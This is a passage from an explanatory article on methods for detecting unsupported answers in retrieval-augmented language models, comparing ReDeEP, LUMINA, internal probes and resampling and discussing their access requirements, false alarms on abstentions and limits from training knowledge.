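ReDeEP, LUMINA and the probes require access to a model's internals, which companies don't normally provide when they offer the model only through an online service. Resampling only requires asking the model the same question again, but generating 20 new answers takes about 20 times as much computation as generating the original.

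One way around this is to have an open model read the closed model's answer. Yeh and colleagues found that LUMINA often worked about as well when a different model did the reading, including on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chen and colleagues found that including other models' answers lowered ReDeEP's AUROC only slightly with Llama-2-7B, but from 0.80 to 0.73 with Llama-2-13B. With either method, the scores then reflect whether the open model would have drawn on the passage to write those words, which is only indirect evidence about the model that wrote them.

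### Reliance on memory is not proof of error

Even a perfect measure of reliance on memory would not show whether an answer is supported, because support depends only on the answer and the passage. A model may write entirely from memory that Gettysburg is in Pennsylvania, and the statement is still supported if the passage contains it. Sun and colleagues themselves point out that conflicts between memory and passage do not always lead to unsupported answers.

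The problem is clearest when the model declines to answer. Yeh and colleagues found that many of LUMINA's false alarms involved passages that were irrelevant or too vague to answer the question. The model had either drawn on its own knowledge or replied that it was unable to answer. The second response was the right one, but its wording drew little on the passages, so LUMINA gave it a high risk score. In a sample of 50 false alarms, GPT-5 attributed 24% to poor passages and another 32% to incorrect human labels.

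Another objection, from Jia and colleagues, is that detectors based on internal signals are limited by gaps and outdated facts in the model's training. This applies most strongly to probes and to resampling without passages. If a model has learned last year's parking price with high confidence, it will repeat that price in every sample. ReDeEP and LUMINA are less affected because they also measure the influence of the current passage, but their knowledge scores still depend on what the model learned in training.

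LUMINA is designed for passages that are relevant, correct and sufficient, so it makes sense to check sufficiency first and set abstentions aside. Among the remaining answers, a high score is a reason to compare the answer with the passage, while a low score is weaker evidence that the passage supports the answer, particularly for figures.
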